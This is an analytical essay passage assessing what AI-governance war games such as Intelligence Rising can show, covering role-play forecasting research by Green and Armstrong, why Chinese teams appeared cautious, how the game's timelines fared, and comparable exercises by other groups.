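The finding that no team delayed deployment for safety reasons is more precise because it gives an exact count, zero. Suppose the games were independent and the choice came up in every one. If teams delayed in more than about 7% of such games, the chance of seeing no delays in 43 games would be below 5%. With only the 17 documented games, that threshold rises to about 16%. Both figures apply only to similar players under the same rules.

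Games are better at showing that something can happen than how often it will. In 1983, an American war game called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) reports that the game helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. One game could do this because it showed a way that trying to control escalation could fail. Similarly, the broken treaties in Intelligence Rising show people drafting an agreement without inspections how it could fail.

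The facilitators describe Intelligence Rising as primarily a teaching game. CSER says one of the game's aims is to make RTAI and its risks "feel more plausible" to policy teams and students. That is a reasonable aim for a class, but it means the people who judged what the games showed had also built them to convey a concern they already held.

### The evidence on role-play

In their 2020 paper, Avin and colleagues gave five conditions for using role-play, three taken from E. A. Parson and two from J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher. The conditions describe problems on which other methods struggle, but they don't show that role-play succeeds on them. As evidence that it does, Avin and colleagues cited Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who reported in 2011 that people forecast conflicts badly when they only imagine themselves in someone else's position, and much better when they act out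 the roles with one another.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) reports an earlier test that used neutral descriptions of six real disputes that participants were unlikely to recognise. Some people, mostly students, read a description and picked the most likely decision from a list of three to six. Game theorists did the same by email. Other participants, again mostly students, each took a role and negotiated in a group, often for less than an hour, then recorded the group's decision. The figures below are the percentages of forecasts that matched the real decision.

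| Dispute | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists and a government over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| A manufacturer's proposal to a distributor | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football players and owners over revenue | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| A steel company's investment | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| A drug company's response to a harmful product | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
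| Nurses and management over pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

Role-play did best in every dispute except the one about the drug company, where only the company's board took part, so the players had no opponent. In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, a comment on the study, Armstrong (2002) considered only the cases with conflicting roles and put role-play's accuracy at 61% and the game theorists' at 28%. He also argued that flaws in the design had favoured the game theorists. Armstrong was not a neutral judge, since 119 of Green's 158 role-play forecasts came from earlier work by him and his colleagues.

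Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied to other commentators that none of their concerns about the study threatened his conclusion. Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, extended the test to eight conflicts, five of them from the earlier research. Role-play forecasts were right 62% of the time, compared with 31% for game theorists and 32% for students using their own judgement. Role-play has therefore kept its advantage, although a small group of researchers produced most of this evidence and reused many of the same cases.

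Green's result carries over to AI only in part. His players faced one dispute with a short list of possible endings, while players of Intelligence Rising write their own moves over an imagined decade. Even at 64% accuracy per decision, a storyline of five independent decisions would be entirely right only about 11% of the time. A single step, such as the runner-up's choice to attack a leader close to RTAI, is therefore a more believable forecast than the whole history of a game.

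Armstrong's review of earlier experiments found role-play most effective when two conflicting parties respond to large changes. AI involves large changes, but Intelligence Rising has four teams, and real AI development has many more parties. Green's players also took their motives from the dispute, whereas a scoring system defines winning for Avin's players.

Many players in the AI games were students and trainees, but this matters less than it might seem. Students produced most of the successful forecasts in Green's research. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, his thesis, found that expertise did not appear to affect accuracy. It also found that forecasters who made structured comparisons with past conflicts were right 45% of the time, which is worse than role-play but better than unaided judgement. Such comparisons are a useful check for anyone who can find suitable precedents for an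 AI race.

The closest parallel to AI in Green's paper is an anecdote. After New Zealand's government split up its electricity generator in 1999, executives at Contact Energy role-played the managers of the competing generators. They behaved so differently from what they expected of a market that the company ignored the result. A manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future". Like AI companies, the executives faced a new kind of competition with few precedents. But people are more likely to tell a researcher about a role-play if its predictions came true.

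### A test case: the careful Chinese team

The facilitators judged the teams playing China to be steadier and more careful about safety than the American teams, and partly for that reason became more accepting of a Chinese victory. This finding would matter a great deal to Western policy if it reflected how the real governments would behave, but there are at least two other explanations for it.

One reason China's team can look steady is that nothing in the rules is designed to unsettle it. A five-turn game contains two American elections. If each were a coin toss, then in three games out of four the presidency would change party at least once. China's players face no such dice roll, although the game's ten years are long enough for a change of leader in Beijing. They also face fewer legal obstacles to taking over a company.

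The other explanation is that most players were Western and less comfortable in Chinese roles. Avin and colleagues had noticed in the early games that many players had at least some idea of what an American president cares about. A player who knows American politics can act out the partisanship and short attention span of its politicians, but one who knows little about Chinese politics may fall back on an image of patient planners or do what seems sensible. For someone from a course on AI risk, that means being careful about safety.

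One online session shows how hard it is to interpret players' behaviour. The players later published accounts of it, and the one playing China, who had played the game before, described secretly building up cyber power while making friendly gestures in public. When Alphabet broke a treaty and went for AGI, China attacked the company's headquarters and servers. China then had the upper hand and spent years checking its own system before deploying it. This was careful, but China no longer had a serious rival to race. The player also doubted that this portrayal of China was realistic, and guessed that real Chinese politicians think more about keeping their positions at home than about influence abroad.

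Testing the finding properly would not be difficult. Rautenbach recommends experimental war games, in which researchers simplify the rules, change one factor at a time and play the game dozens or hundreds of times. They could remove the American elections from half of the sessions, or give China a succession crisis, and see whether the difference in caution remained. They could also recruit players who have worked in Chinese companies or studied Chinese politics. Until somebody does this, the finding is a reason to question the assumption that China would be reckless if it took the lead, but only weak evidence that it would be cautious.

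### The game as a forecast

By the time of the 43-game study, real events had moved closer to the game's fast timeline than to its designers' own estimates. In 2020, Avin and colleagues had listed that timeline among the game's limitations and said they warned players about it in every debrief. They had chosen it partly for drama and partly because they thought decision-makers needed to prepare if transformative AI was only decades away.

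This mainly suggests that the designers' own forecasts were too slow. It is not a success for role-play as a method, because the designers, not the players, set the pace before play began. The research chart is a better example of foresight, since developers have built their leading models largely from large language models and reinforcement learning, which correspond roughly to the chart's two lanes. But the chart also came from the designers' reading of the field, not from the sessions.

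The choice of companies has aged less well. The company teams always played established giants, never start-ups such as OpenAI, whose release of ChatGPT set off much of the commercial race that followed. In the online session described above, the facilitator ran OpenAI and Sony as background companies. The four teams agreed to stop most research on new capabilities, and only then realised that the background companies would carry on. Alphabet's player later gave this as one reason for breaking the agreement.

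Leaving out start-ups probably makes the game too optimistic about agreements, because two governments and two companies can all negotiate around one table. It also makes the final safety checks look easier. If six developers each had an independent 80% chance of deploying a safe system, all six would do so only 26% of the time. A start-up that depends on its next round of investment may also find it harder to wait than a company with a profitable search engine.

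### What players took away

Avin and colleagues reported in 2020 that most players wanted to play again and many wanted to read more about the subject. This shows that people enjoyed the game, but not whether they understood AI policy better afterwards or acted differently.

A player on the American team in the same online session began by promoting a treaty on AI safety, but later agreed to ignore Alphabet's work on cyber weapons because China was close to winning. Alphabet used the opportunity to pursue AGI, and the treaty collapsed within minutes. The player found it unnerving to have given up on cooperation so easily, and said the experience made vivid how a few rushed mistakes could end in disaster.

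The same player recognised that a rival's victory would be better than everyone losing, but felt that acting on this would spoil a competitive game. This is direct evidence, though from only one person, that some of the racing comes from wanting to play the game well. The player suggested adding a way for all the teams to win together.

Nobody yet knows how common such reactions are. Mani and colleagues planned to publish an evaluation of how the game affects players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues still described it as "forthcoming" in February 2025, and it does not seem to have appeared by December 2026. A useful evaluation would question players before the game and again some months later, and compare them with similar people who had only read about the same issues. The facilitators believe the game teaches players about the complexity of AI governance, but they mostly see players on the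 day of the game, when the experience is fresh.

### Exercises by other teams

The best-known similar exercise comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, helped organise a session in November 2024 at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, California. The scenario was very rapid AI progress in 2027. The podcaster Nathan Labenz, who took part, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* that the game included a war between the United States and China even though the AI systems were fairly benign.

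This matches one of the more important patterns in Intelligence Rising, in which states went to war over what AI might do for a rival, before any system had gone out of control. The match is some evidence because the two games have different rules, but their players come from similar circles. The Curve brought together people from AI companies, universities, safety organisations and national security, and Intelligence Rising usually draws its players from all but the last of these groups. The games also share a weakness. Someone who played a version of the AI Futures game lasting six hours or more complained that the results depended on the game master's quick, improvised judgements.

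*AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a three-hour exercise held in Warsaw in September 2025 for 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement, who played governments, AI laboratories, food companies, campaigners and journalists. According to the organisers' summary, moves by the great powers and shocks to the food supply repeatedly overrode the campaigners' efforts, and governments worried about war cracked down on mass protest. Great-power conflict thus dominated even a game about farm animals, but this may have been a result of the design, which the organisers had adapted from the AI Futures exercise after first running it unchanged.

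Google DeepMind's game about AI and science is also limited as an independent check on Avin's results. In an essay that The Living Library republished, the company's team says it built on the example of Intelligence Rising and used the five conditions from the 2020 paper to choose the game's subject.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has used a more distinct format. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players act as senior members of the US National Security Council. They discuss an AI crisis and the options their staff have prepared, then recommend a response to the president. The format is suited to studying how American officials might handle such a crisis, but it can't show whether rival states would race or keep a treaty, because all the players are on the same side.
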